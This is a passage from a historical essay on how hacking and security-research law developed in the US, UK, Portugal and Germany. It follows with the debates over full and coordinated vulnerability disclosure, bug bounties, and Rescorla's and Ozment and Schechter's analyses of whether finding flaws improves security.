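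Neidorf's trial opened in July 1990. Within a week, the government dropped the charges after his lawyers showed that anyone could order similar information from another telephone company for $13. Neidorf still had legal bills of about $100,000. The hackers who had broken into BellSouth's computers went to prison. It seems sensible to treat breaking in differently from publishing, but the prosecutors had not done so.

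The same document led the Secret Service to Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas. One of its employees ran a bulletin board at home that had carried Phrack. In March 1990 agents took the company's computers, including the one that ran its own bulletin board and held 162 undelivered private messages, and the draft of a game about futuristic hackers. The company laid off nearly half its staff. The government never charged it. In 1993 a judge awarded the company about $51,000 because the agents had unlawfully seized a publisher's work, and also found that they had violated the privacy of the bulletin board's users.

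The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which John Perry Barlow, Mitch Kapor and John Gilmore founded in July 1990, supported that lawsuit. Barlow had been questioned by an FBI agent who barely understood the computer crime he was investigating. The phreaks of 1972 had no such organisation, but after 1990 a hacker or researcher who received a threatening letter could sometimes get a lawyer who knew the subject.

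### Britain's forgery case

British prosecutors tried and failed to apply an existing law to hacking. In 1984 and 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold explored Prestel, British Telecom's counterpart to the German Btx service. Schifreen got in by typing ten 2s as a customer number and 1234 as the password. They eventually reached Prince Philip's mailbox.

Britain had no law against unauthorised access, so prosecutors charged the two men with forgery. They argued that entering someone else's password created a "false instrument" in the memory where Prestel held the password while checking it. A jury convicted them in 1986, but the Court of Appeal overturned the verdict. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed that Parliament had never meant the forgery law to cover a password that a computer stored briefly and then erased.

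Parliament filled the gap with the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Section 1 makes it a crime to try to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. This applies even to people who cause no damage, take nothing and mean no harm, and there is no public-interest defence. The Act was clearer than the forgery law but harsher on people who were merely curious than American wire-fraud law, which requires a scheme to cheat someone.

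Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated £30 to victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami through a charity website, then became worried that the site was a fraud. He tested its security by adding a few characters to its web address, which set off an alarm. In 2005, a judge convicted him and fined him £400, although nobody suggested that he wanted to steal anything.

### Copyright law and gag orders

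In 1998 the US Congress gave companies another way to stop researchers by passing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which made it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The ban was meant to stop people copying films and music, but software is also copyrighted, so it could apply to a researcher who bypassed a program's access controls to look for flaws. Congress exempted security testing, but only if the computer's owner gave permission. A separate exemption for encryption research required researchers to make a good-faith effort to get permission.

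The first famous threat was made against researchers who had taken part in a public challenge. In September 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove digital watermarks from songs. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded and turned down the prize money, which would have required them to keep their methods secret. In April 2001 an official at the Recording Industry Association of America warned them that publishing could lead to legal action under the DMCA, and they withdrew their paper from a conference that month. After they sued, the association said it had never intended to take them to court, and they presented the paper in August, about four months late. Their suit was then dismissed without a ruling on whether the research had been legal.

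In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to explain at DEF CON how to get free rides on Boston's public transport by altering the data on its tickets. The transport authority sued under the CFAA, and a judge ordered them not to give the talk. The order did little to keep the flaws secret, because people at the conference already had the slides and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to its public court filing. Ten days later, after the conference had ended, another judge let the order lapse. He thought the CFAA's ban on transmitting harmful code to a computer probably did not cover speaking to an audience.

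The authority had a real worry about fraud, as AT&T had in 1972, but it sued students who planned to describe a flaw. It did not have to show that they had ridden without paying.

### How American rules loosened

The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from the DMCA every three years, approved one for good-faith security research in October 2015. Most of it took effect a year later, and at first it covered mainly consumer devices, cars, voting machines and some medical devices. Revisions in 2018 removed the limits on types of device. Researchers must still have obtained the device lawfully or have the owner's permission, and they remain liable under other laws. The exemption also covers only bypassing a digital lock, not distributing a tool for doing so.

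The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for about $5,000. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded authorized access. It held that a person does so only by getting information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason.

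The majority compared this to gates that are either up or down. But in a footnote it left open whether a gate has to be technical or can also be a rule in a contract or policy. The bank customer who changes 1041 to 1042 therefore faces less legal risk than before, but she still can't be sure that what she did is legal.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy would have helped researchers like Cuthbert if they had been in the United States. However, it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

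Export rules went through a similar cycle in a few years. In 2013 the roughly forty countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on weapons and sensitive technology, agreed to control "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered systems for creating and operating such software, and the technology needed to develop it. A detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as such technology, so a researcher might need an export licence to send it to a foreign software company.

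When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile, and shelved the proposal. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal uncertainty in Japan, which had already adopted the controls. In December 2017 the member countries exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They had not meant to restrict this research, and they fixed the rules once security companies and researchers, who were by then much better organised than the phreaks had been, explained the problem.

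### Portugal, Germany and Britain

Portugal has gone further than a prosecutors' policy and changed its law. ECIJA's *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime* explains that any unauthorised access could previously be a crime there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* reports that an amendment published on 4 December 2025 exempts people who look for vulnerabilities in the public interest. The change took effect on 3 April 2026, according to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026).

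The Portuguese law protects researchers only if they do no more than is necessary to find a flaw, report it immediately, and do not misuse personal data or seek a profit beyond their normal pay. They may not use phishing or disrupt a service. The 414s would not have qualified, because they told none of the owners, and neither would the Chaos Computer Club, which ran up charges of 134,000 marks before going on television. A careful researcher working alone could qualify without permission or a professional licence. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* credits Daniel Cuthbert, now head of cybersecurity research at the bank Santander, with drawing attention to the law.

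Germany is still debating a similar change. A justice ministry draft from November 2024 lapsed when the government fell. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, August 2026), a paper from the German Informatics Society, again called for reform of the hacking offences to protect people who report flaws.

British reform has been slower. The government announced a review of the Computer Misuse Act in May 2021, and its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, later recommended a public interest defence, according to a member of parliament in the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 52*. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that on 3 December 2025, the day before Portugal published its law, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised researchers a legal defence. In February 2026, members of parliament withdrew two proposals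 for further reviews after ministers assured them that reform was coming, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

The plan that emerged in May was very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plan, that the defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, before they could check that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify, which would exclude amateurs. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the workforce, had that accreditation. They would have to do the tests personally, which leaves the status of automated AI tools unclear.

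The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal and had to balance research against national security. Officials reportedly fear that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. British companies reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. The comparison is the industry's own, and Germans who are calling for reform would be unlikely to describe their law as a model. Still, the comparison means that the Home Office should have to show a case in which a research defence let a criminal escape.

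By summer 2026 the CyberUp Campaign was still waiting for the promised bill, according to its *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. Police leaders were meanwhile pressing for new Cybercrime Risk Orders, citing the prosecution over the hacking of London's transport authority (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*).

### Deterrence and chilled research

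Wire-fraud and toll-fraud charges mostly affected people who had taken something, while the bans on publishing plans and bypassing copyright locks mostly affected people who had explained something, as did the case against Neidorf. The CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act covered both groups because they criminalise unauthorised access, which a thief and a researcher can gain in the same way.

There is little evidence that even the fraud cases deterred committed phreaks. By Rosenbaum's account, the raids of 1972 broke up groups in Seattle, San Francisco, Cleveland and Long Island, and at that year's phreak convention telephone company agents seemed to outnumber the phreaks. A year later the convention had moved from a basement room to the hotel's ballroom. Many of the phreaks wore masks, which suggests that they took the risk of arrest seriously but were unwilling to quit. Draper was back in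 court in 1976, when he became the first phreak to go to federal prison, and again in 1978. Prosecution may have worked better on casual users with more to lose, such as the businessmen who bought blue boxes, but there is no count of how many people it deterred from buying one.

Research that the law has deterred is just as hard to count, and much of the evidence comes from people who want the law changed. *CyberUp reacts to new amendment tabled to Data (Use and Access) Bill* cites the CyberUp Campaign's own finding that nearly two-thirds of British security professionals think the Computer Misuse Act hinders their work. Industry bodies also told The Record that some companies move sensitive research abroad, but did not name any. Their claim is more persuasive than an opinion poll because moving work costs money.

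Individual cases are better evidence that legal risk discourages researchers from disclosing flaws. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious weakness in Intel's system for protecting digital video but would not publish it, because he often travelled to the United States and feared prosecution under the DMCA. In 2021 Germany's Christian Democratic party filed a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann, a researcher who had told it that its campaign app exposed personal data. The party apologised and withdrew the complaint, but the Chaos Computer Club said it would no longer report flaws to the party.

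The clearest harm to the public involved music CDs. In 2005 Felten and his student Alex Halderman discovered that copy protection on some Sony BMG discs secretly installed software that left customers' computers open to attack. They spent about a month consulting lawyers about the DMCA before they were ready to publish. Another researcher announced the problem first, and until then people kept buying the discs and putting them in their computers.

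## How did hackers and software companies agree on rules for reporting flaws?

People kept quiet about flaws partly because of the legal risk and partly because reporting them privately often achieved nothing. Schneier (2001) describes in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, how reporting worked before the mid-1990s. Someone who found a vulnerability told the vendor, the company that made the software. From 1988 the finder could instead tell CERT, the emergency team that DARPA set up after the Morris worm. CERT checked the report, alerted the vendor and published an advisory once a fix was ready.

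Because CERT waited for a fix before publicizing a flaw, a vendor that did nothing got no bad publicity. Schneier says many flaws therefore went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened or smeared researchers who went public. His complaint is believable, although he ran a security company and had strong opinions about vendors. The Bundespost had done much the same in 1984, ignoring the Chaos Computer Club's warnings until the club went on television.

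### Bugtraq

On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could describe a security hole and discuss how to close it. At first nobody edited the messages. CERT's advisories reached administrators late and often left out how a flaw worked, but a Bugtraq post could give every detail within minutes. The first archived message, from a hacker named Peter Shipley, had a recent CERT advisory's number as its subject line. A mathematician at the University of Florida replied that the message contained exactly what he wanted to know "without a bunch of legal noise".

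Bugtraq became the centre of a movement for full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a vulnerability to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. Goerzen and Coleman call the mailing list a trading zone because hackers and the administrators they might have attacked read the same messages. People wrote from NASA addresses and from domains such as dis.org. Chasin began to screen posts in June 1995 because of too much chatter. Screening later also helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and exploits (programs that use a vulnerability to attack) containing hidden malicious code.

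### The argument over publishing

Schneier starts his case for full disclosure by noting that the person who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it. He pictures the danger from a flaw as a curve that rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an exploit, and falls, though never to zero, after the vendor releases a patch. The aim is to minimize the total danger over the flaw's lifetime.

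Suppose a vendor would fix a flaw in 10 days if it were made public but would take 90 days if it were reported privately. Secrecy is better if no attacker has found the flaw, because publishing it would needlessly expose customers for 10 days. But if attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy leaves customers exposed for 90 days without warning. The better policy therefore depends on how often attackers find the same flaws and how much longer vendors take to fix them without public pressure.

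Schneier also argued that reports had to include complete details. A vendor could deny a vague report or dismiss a precise one as theoretical, but it could not dismiss a working demonstration. Customers could also use the demonstration to check that the patch worked.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, argued against publishing instructions for exploiting flaws in October 2001, soon after the Code Red and Nimda worms. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, pointed out that somebody had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws used by those two worms and three others. Some of the worms even copied the published code and file names. He argued that an administrator does not need to know how an attack works to install a patch, just as a person does not need to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. Publication had also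 failed to frighten customers into protecting themselves. Few had installed the patches, although vendors had released them long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before.

Culp's evidence about the copied code is strong, and publishing an exploit plainly saved the worms' authors some work. But that evidence does not show that finders should have given vendors more time, because the fixes already existed. Only keeping the details secret after the fixes were released might have helped, and probably not for long, since an attacker can compare a program before and after a patch to see what changed. As Schneier noted, Microsoft also had a commercial interest in less publicity, and Gartner had recently issued a warning about its web server.

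Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their tone suggests. Culp did not want to stop people from discussing vulnerabilities. Schneier thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, and he wanted finders to give vendors a few weeks' notice. But Schneier wanted finders to set a publication date and stick to it, while Culp wanted them to wait for the patch. Much of the later negotiation was about who would control that date.

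### Hackers against disclosure

Some hackers also wanted to end full disclosure. Matt Goerzen describes them in an essay for *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (Slayton, Muller and colleagues, 2024). In early 2001, an Icelandic group, security.is, launched a website for what it called the Anti-Security Movement. Its manifesto said that each exploit posted on Bugtraq led to a disaster because children around the world downloaded it and attacked unprepared administrators. Much of this resembled Culp's argument, but he wanted people who found flaws to tell the vendor, whereas the hackers mostly wanted to tell nobody.

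Some hackers opposed full disclosure because they thought security companies profited from it, since every published exploit produced more attacks and frightened more customers. Others resented people who posted an exploit without its author's consent, or who gave away work that made software companies richer. One contributor feared that a perfectly secure internet would leave people no way to resist a police state. Hackers who had been using a flaw to get into computers also lost their access when vendors patched it.

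The complaint about security companies was the most reasonable. Marcus Ranum, a security engineer with no sympathy for the underground, made it in 1999, advising readers to ask whether the person announcing a flaw also sold the solution. Schneier was tired of such companies too. This is a reason to distrust some announcements, but keeping flaws from the people who could fix them would have left everyone else exposed to anyone who knew about them. In 2003, a member of security.is known as Digit admitted that, despite the talk of a safer internet, the members really wanted to keep their exploits private so they could go on using them for a while.

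In 2002 a rougher campaign called Project Mayhem overshadowed the movement. Its supporters broke into the computers of hackers who worked in the security industry and published their emails. Their list of targets included Eugene Spafford, the Purdue computer scientist who had analysed the Morris worm. They hacked so many capable people that being hacked became a mark of distinction. The campaign showed that some security professionals could not protect themselves, but its calls for violence and its racist jokes drove away many people who might have listened to the criticism.

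### Setting a timetable

In June 2000 a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy, whose real name is Jeff Forristal, published a policy that anyone who found a flaw could adopt by linking to it. A University of Fribourg chronology calls it the first known attempt to formalise how finders should deal with vendors. Under the second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, the finder emailed the vendor, trying company addresses such as "security" or "support" if the vendor listed no contact. The vendor had five working days, by the finder's calendar, to send a reply other than an automatic one, and then had to send an update at least every five working days. If the vendor stayed silent, the finder was supposed to publish the flaw.

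Rain Forest Puppy's policy gave vendors five days to answer a report, but a vendor that kept talking could have months to write the fix. Rain Forest Puppy told vendors who wanted longer to reply that, strictly speaking, they were not entitled to any time. In return for the notice, the vendor should credit the finder by name. The policy strongly discouraged payment, partly because a request for money could look like extortion. Finders could decide how much detail to publish, including whether to release an exploit.

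That October, CERT announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, so vendors could no longer hold up an advisory indefinitely by not responding. It could move the date in unusual cases, for example if attackers were already using the flaw. Paying subscribers, however, heard about flaws at once, and Schneier worried that this would create a privileged group of insiders. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from the team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, still uses 45 days as its example, and a CERT/CC guide gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range.

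The most ambitious attempt came in February 2002 from Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake. Their proposal grew out of discussions at a Microsoft conference the previous November, according to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*. Wysopal, the "Weld" who co-wrote the L0pht's 1997 advisory on Windows passwords, had also helped with the first RFPolicy. Despite his role in both documents, Axios' *Lessons from history's great hacker groups* (2019) is too generous in crediting the L0pht with the whole idea of warning a vendor and then publishing on a fixed date.

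*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) set duties for both the software vendor and the person who found the flaw. The vendor had to confirm receipt of the report within 7 days, give a proper response within 10 and try to fix the flaw within 30. If it needed longer, it had to explain why, and the finder should allow more time if the vendor was acting in good faith. Once a patch was out, the vendor could ask the finder to hold back technical details for up to 30 more days while customers installed it. If the vendor did not answer, the finder should bring in a coordinator such as CERT, and the finder and coordinator could announce the flaw once the time for a fix had run out.

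Some of the other duties addressed old complaints from hackers. Vendors had to accept reports from people who were not customers, and they were supposed to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the product as well as fixing the reported one.

Christey and Wysopal submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, but soon withdrew it. That December, Christey (2002) explained on an IETF mailing list that many members doubted whether a technical standards body should regulate human behaviour. Even the 30-day period had been controversial, because some researchers and administrators wanted it shorter and some vendors wanted it longer. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments. Christey also worried that the White House, which had become interested in the subject, was forgetting how many finders were amateurs or lived outside the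 United States.

### Google's deadline

The argument resumed in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a flaw in Windows XP five days after reporting it. He said Microsoft would not commit to fixing it within 60 days. By the end of the month Microsoft had counted attacks on more than 10,000 computers. In July Google's security staff proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit for serious flaws. Microsoft stopped using the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who disagreed was irresponsible. It switched to "coordinated disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period.

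In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as its own. It gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before its report automatically became public. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google had a reason to be strict, since a deadline puts little pressure on large companies if they can extend it by asking. But publishing two days early probably put customers at some risk without making the fix arrive sooner. A month later Google allowed up to 14 extra days for vendors with a patch on the way, and stopped letting deadlines fall on weekends and American public holidays.

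Project Zero's later changes concerned customers who were slow to install patches. Suppose a vendor fixed a flaw on day 20. Under the original rule, Google could publish the details as soon as the patch came out, so a quick vendor gave its customers less time to prepare. From January 2020, Google normally waited until day 90. Since April 2021, it has published the details 30 days after the fix, which here means day 50. If the vendor has no fix by day 90 and no extension, Google still publishes the details immediately. For flaws that attackers are already using, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

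In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The announcement is meant for companies that build products on someone else's software. These companies often learn late that they will need to pass on a fix.

### The international standards

Two international standards made coordinated disclosure an ordinary company procedure. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how a vendor deals with outsiders, including how it receives reports, keeps finders informed and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, first published in 2013, covers the vendor's internal work, from checking a report to developing and releasing the fix. Both have since been revised.

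Neither standard sets a deadline for a fix, and neither binds the finder. If a vendor does not answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, but the standards set no date by which the flaw must be made public. They help companies that want to handle reports well and customers who want to require this by contract, but they do little about vendors that choose to ignore reports.

The table shows what each set of rules would mean for a flaw reported on Monday 1 March.

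| Rules | The vendor never replies | The vendor cooperates and needs 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy (2000) | The finder publishes after 8 March. | The finder should wait if the vendor sends regular news and has good reasons. |
| CERT (2000) | CERT publishes on about 15 April. | CERT publishes on about 15 April, before the fix, unless it makes an exception. |
| Christey and Wysopal's draft (2002) | The finder brings in a coordinator. They can announce the flaw from 31 March. | The finder should agree to an extension, then hold back details for up to 30 days after the fix if asked. |
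| Project Zero (since 2021) | Google publishes on Tuesday 1 June, because day 90 is a Sunday and the Monday is an American public holiday. | The fix comes out on 30 April and the details about 30 days later. |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | The finder can ask a coordinator for help. There is no set date. | The vendor publishes an advisory when the fix is ready. |

### Paying for flaws

RFPolicy treated payment as improper, but Netscape had already tried a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities under set rules. In September 1995 two graduate students at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, took apart Netscape's web browser and found that it chose its encryption keys predictably, partly from the time of day. Three weeks later Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of its next browser, offering cash for serious security flaws and company merchandise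 for lesser ones.

Few large companies copied Netscape for the next fifteen years, though Mozilla, which took over its browser code, began paying $500 for serious flaws in 2004. From 2002, a security company called iDefense bought flaws from finders and warned its own customers before the public. Christey called this practice "pay-to-play", a description he admitted was a little crude. Governments bought flaws too, usually to exploit them. In 2009 three well-known researchers declared "no more free bugs". They had a point, since vendors offered only a line of thanks for skilled work that others would pay thousands of dollars for. Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in 2010.

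Microsoft held out against paying bounties until June 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for a new way of defeating the defences built into Windows and up to $50,000 more for an idea that would block such an attack. For 30 days, it also paid up to $11,000 for flaws in the test version of Internet Explorer 11. Katie Moussouris, a former hacker who ran the programme and helped to edit the ISO standards, had noticed that brokers rarely bought flaws in unfinished software. By paying during the test period, Microsoft could get reports early without outbidding anyone.

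The US Defense Department went next, with help from Moussouris and the bounty company HackerOne. Its pilot, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered five public websites. More than 1,400 hackers registered, and over 250 of them submitted at least one report. The department judged 138 reports to be valid, new and worth a bounty. The pilot cost about $150,000, half of which went to the hackers, so each valid report cost roughly $1,090. Ash Carter, the defence secretary, said an ordinary outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. He was promoting his own programme and nobody carried out the audit, but even a much cheaper one would probably have cost more than the pilot.

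Hackers had to be eligible to work in the United States, and those who earned a bounty had to pass a criminal background check. That November the department adopted a broader policy that let anyone report a flaw in any of its public websites. It paid nothing for these reports, but it promised not to take legal action against people who followed its rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. Under such a policy, a teenager like Neal Patrick of the 414s would have had somewhere to send a report, if he had stayed within the rules.

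Bounties also brought new risks. In his essay for Slayton and colleagues, Ryan Ellis points out that a bounty company holds a large collection of unfixed flaws. In 2019 a HackerOne analyst accidentally sent a hacker the code that kept the analyst logged in, and the hacker used it to get into the analyst's account. He could have read reports from a small share of the company's programmes. HackerOne paid him $20,000 for reporting the problem. In 2022 a HackerOne employee copied hackers' reports and submitted them elsewhere under a false name to collect the money. Ellis proposes fixing flaws faster, so that a stolen report soon becomes worthless. This is sensible, but hard for a company that launches a bounty before it has enough staff to deal with the reports.

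### From hacker to security researcher

In the early 1990s, many computer professionals thought that hiring a hacker to protect a network was like hiring an arsonist as a fire marshal. By the end of the decade, companies were recruiting hackers to test their defences. Goerzen and Coleman give two reasons for the change. Hackers took part in full disclosure, which let other technologists see the quality of their work, and they changed their public image through stunts, friendly journalists and the labels "white hat", "black hat" and "grey hat". White hats stayed within the law and helped to fix flaws, black hats broke in, and grey hats did some of each.

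Bugtraq let hackers become "security researchers", known for finding flaws instead of using them. The argument that vendors were to blame for insecure products also helped, since it made hackers look like the customer's allies. This persuasively explains how hackers earned trust, but it explains less about why companies suddenly wanted to pay for that trust. Their interest probably had more to do with online shopping, the internet boom and, after September 2001, government spending on security, though the hackers' own efforts put them in a position to benefit.

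Many hackers who had published under handles began using their real names, because employers needed to know who they were hiring and a reputation was worth more when it was attached to a real person. In 2000, Rain Forest Puppy could negotiate with a vendor without saying who he was, but a hacker who wanted to be paid by the Pentagon in 2016 had to give a real identity.

Hackers also became less independent. Goerzen and Coleman argue in *Hacking Security* that hackers' willingness to antagonise vendors had forced the vendors to act, and that many hackers "lost their oppositional edge" once they joined the industry. An incident at @stake, the firm that had absorbed the L0pht, supports this. In September 2003 its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, co-wrote a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger to security. Microsoft was an @stake customer, and within a day of the report's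 release @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. Microsoft denied having asked for this, and @stake may have acted without being asked.

Still, an employee can get a company to fix problems that an outsider can only complain about. Moussouris probably did more for independent finders from inside Microsoft than she could have by insulting it. The trade-off was worse for hackers who lived on bounties. They kept their freedom to choose targets, but Ellis compares their position to other gig work, in which workers bear the risk of earning nothing.

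The new profession also defined security problems narrowly. Alex Stamos, who had worked at @stake and later became Facebook's head of security, told a conference in 2019 that most of the harm people suffer from technology comes from "abuse", such as harassment, in which the product works as designed. Paying hackers to find ways around a password check doesn't help someone whose former partner is stalking them online. Adam Shostack, who was present for much of the period, thinks Goerzen and Coleman tell its history well, but objects to their claim that only later communities properly took up problems such as surveillance. In the mid-1990s the cypherpunks, activists who promoted encryption and overlapped with the hackers, were already building tools against surveillance.

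Some hackers, including political activists and people who simply liked breaking in, did not fit the new role or did not want it. Stephen Watt, one of the speakers who mocked the white hats at DEF CON in 2002, later went to prison for writing a program that thieves used to steal payment card numbers. Others kept the Anti-Security name but chose different targets. In 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to repressive governments. Four years later Fisher borrowed the industry's idea of a bug bounty, offering to pay hackers who broke into banks and private prison companies and leaked documents of public interest.

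## Does outside exploration make systems safer?

Disclosure deadlines and bug bounties rest on the assumption that outsiders make software safer by finding and reporting flaws. The best-known challenge to that assumption is *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, presented at a workshop in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005. He thought that finding and reporting flaws might be doing more harm than good.

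A security flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it. When a researcher reports one, the vendor announces a fix, and attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement. They can then break into the computers of customers who have not installed the fix, and many customers take months to install it. If the researcher says nothing, customers are harmed only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently.

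Reporting flaws could still improve security by leaving fewer of them, so that attackers have to search harder for the next one. But if a program has so many flaws that removing fifty makes no noticeable difference, attackers will find others.

### Publish or keep quiet?

In Rescorla's comparison, p is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, S is the harm attackers do while they exploit it in secret, and P is the harm they do after publication but before customers install the patch.

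Publishing costs P. Keeping quiet costs nothing if no attacker finds the flaw. If one does, customers suffer the secret attacks, and once somebody notices these, the vendor publishes a fix and customers suffer the public attacks too. The expected cost of silence is therefore p × (S + P), and publishing is better only if this is greater than P. Subtracting p × P from both sides gives:

p × S > (1 − p) × P

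The left side is the secret exploitation that publication is expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected harm from revealing a flaw that attackers would never have found.

The numbers below are invented. They count break-ins resulting from one flaw.

| Situation | p | S | P | Break-ins if published | Expected break-ins if kept quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 600 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
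| Attackers often find the same flaws | 50% | 600 | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| Most computers install patches automatically | 10% | 600 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Attackers keep the secret for years | 10% | 4,000 | 400 | 400 | 440 |

At the starting point, publishing causes 300 more break-ins than silence, and p would have to exceed 40% to reverse this. But changing any one of the three quantities can reverse the result. Automatic updates do so without changing what attackers know. The blue box case had a very large P, because AT&T needed many years to replace its signalling and fraud spread in the meantime.

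Rescorla went further and argued that delay has value even if attackers will eventually find every flaw. Economists usually count a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. He calculated that with a discount of 3% a year, publishing immediately makes sense only if secret exploitation would add at least 12% to the total harm, a threshold that rises to about 52% with a discount of 12%. He doubted that secret exploitation added even 12%, because heavy exploitation gets noticed, and he cited an estimate that secret flaws leak after about a month.

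People on a cryptography mailing list criticised the argument in June 2004. Ariel Waissbein told Rescorla that the real benefit came when the security community learned from its mistakes and found general solutions. Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) rejected the idea that other people were unlikely to find a flaw he had found, since "a lot of experience tells me very much the opposite". Rescorla replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough. Arnold Reinhold, also writing to Rescorla, objected to treating all attackers alike. He argued that terrorists, organised criminals and hostile governments were probably saving up flaws for later, while hackers who showed off might serve as unpaid testers.

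Waissbein's objection matters most for judging amateurs, and Rescorla largely conceded it. His paper covers the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and he writes that research into new kinds may well be worthwhile. The blue box and the L0pht's attack on Windows passwords both taught engineers something about design, so his argument is weaker against them than against the discovery of another buffer overflow.

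### Does the supply of flaws run out?

Rescorla could not measure p directly, so he tried to infer it from the supply of flaws. If researchers find flaws in random order, the chance that someone will rediscover a particular flaw can't be higher than the share of all flaws that people ever find. If people find 50 of a program's 1,000 flaws during its lifetime, that chance is at most 5%. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but if they are running out, the rate of discovery should fall.

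He looked for such a fall in a public US government database of vulnerabilities. He found no convincing decline in any of the four operating systems he examined, which included Windows NT 4.0, with 111 flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even when he pooled all the data in a way that exaggerated any decline, people took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws.

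This is weak evidence that the supply of flaws never shrinks. Rescorla admitted that the records were poor, and a real decline could easily go undetected with so few flaws and so much monthly variation. His argument that such a large effort should have produced a visible result is stronger.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), looked for one in better data. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, because its entire history of changes was public. They searched old versions of the source code to find when each of 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years had first appeared. They found that 87 were already in the version the study started with.

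Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The ranges of statistical uncertainty, roughly 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a model fitted to the data, the rate fell from about one old flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The model also suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws. Progress was slow, though, as half of the reported old flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years after the release of the first version studied.

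Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching. If interest in OpenBSD's old code had faded, reports would have fallen without any improvement in security. They chose a project whose developers were unusually keen to fix flaws, so their result shows what sustained searching and repair can achieve but offers little evidence about vendors that ignore reports. They also did not separate flaws found by amateurs from those found by OpenBSD's own developers.

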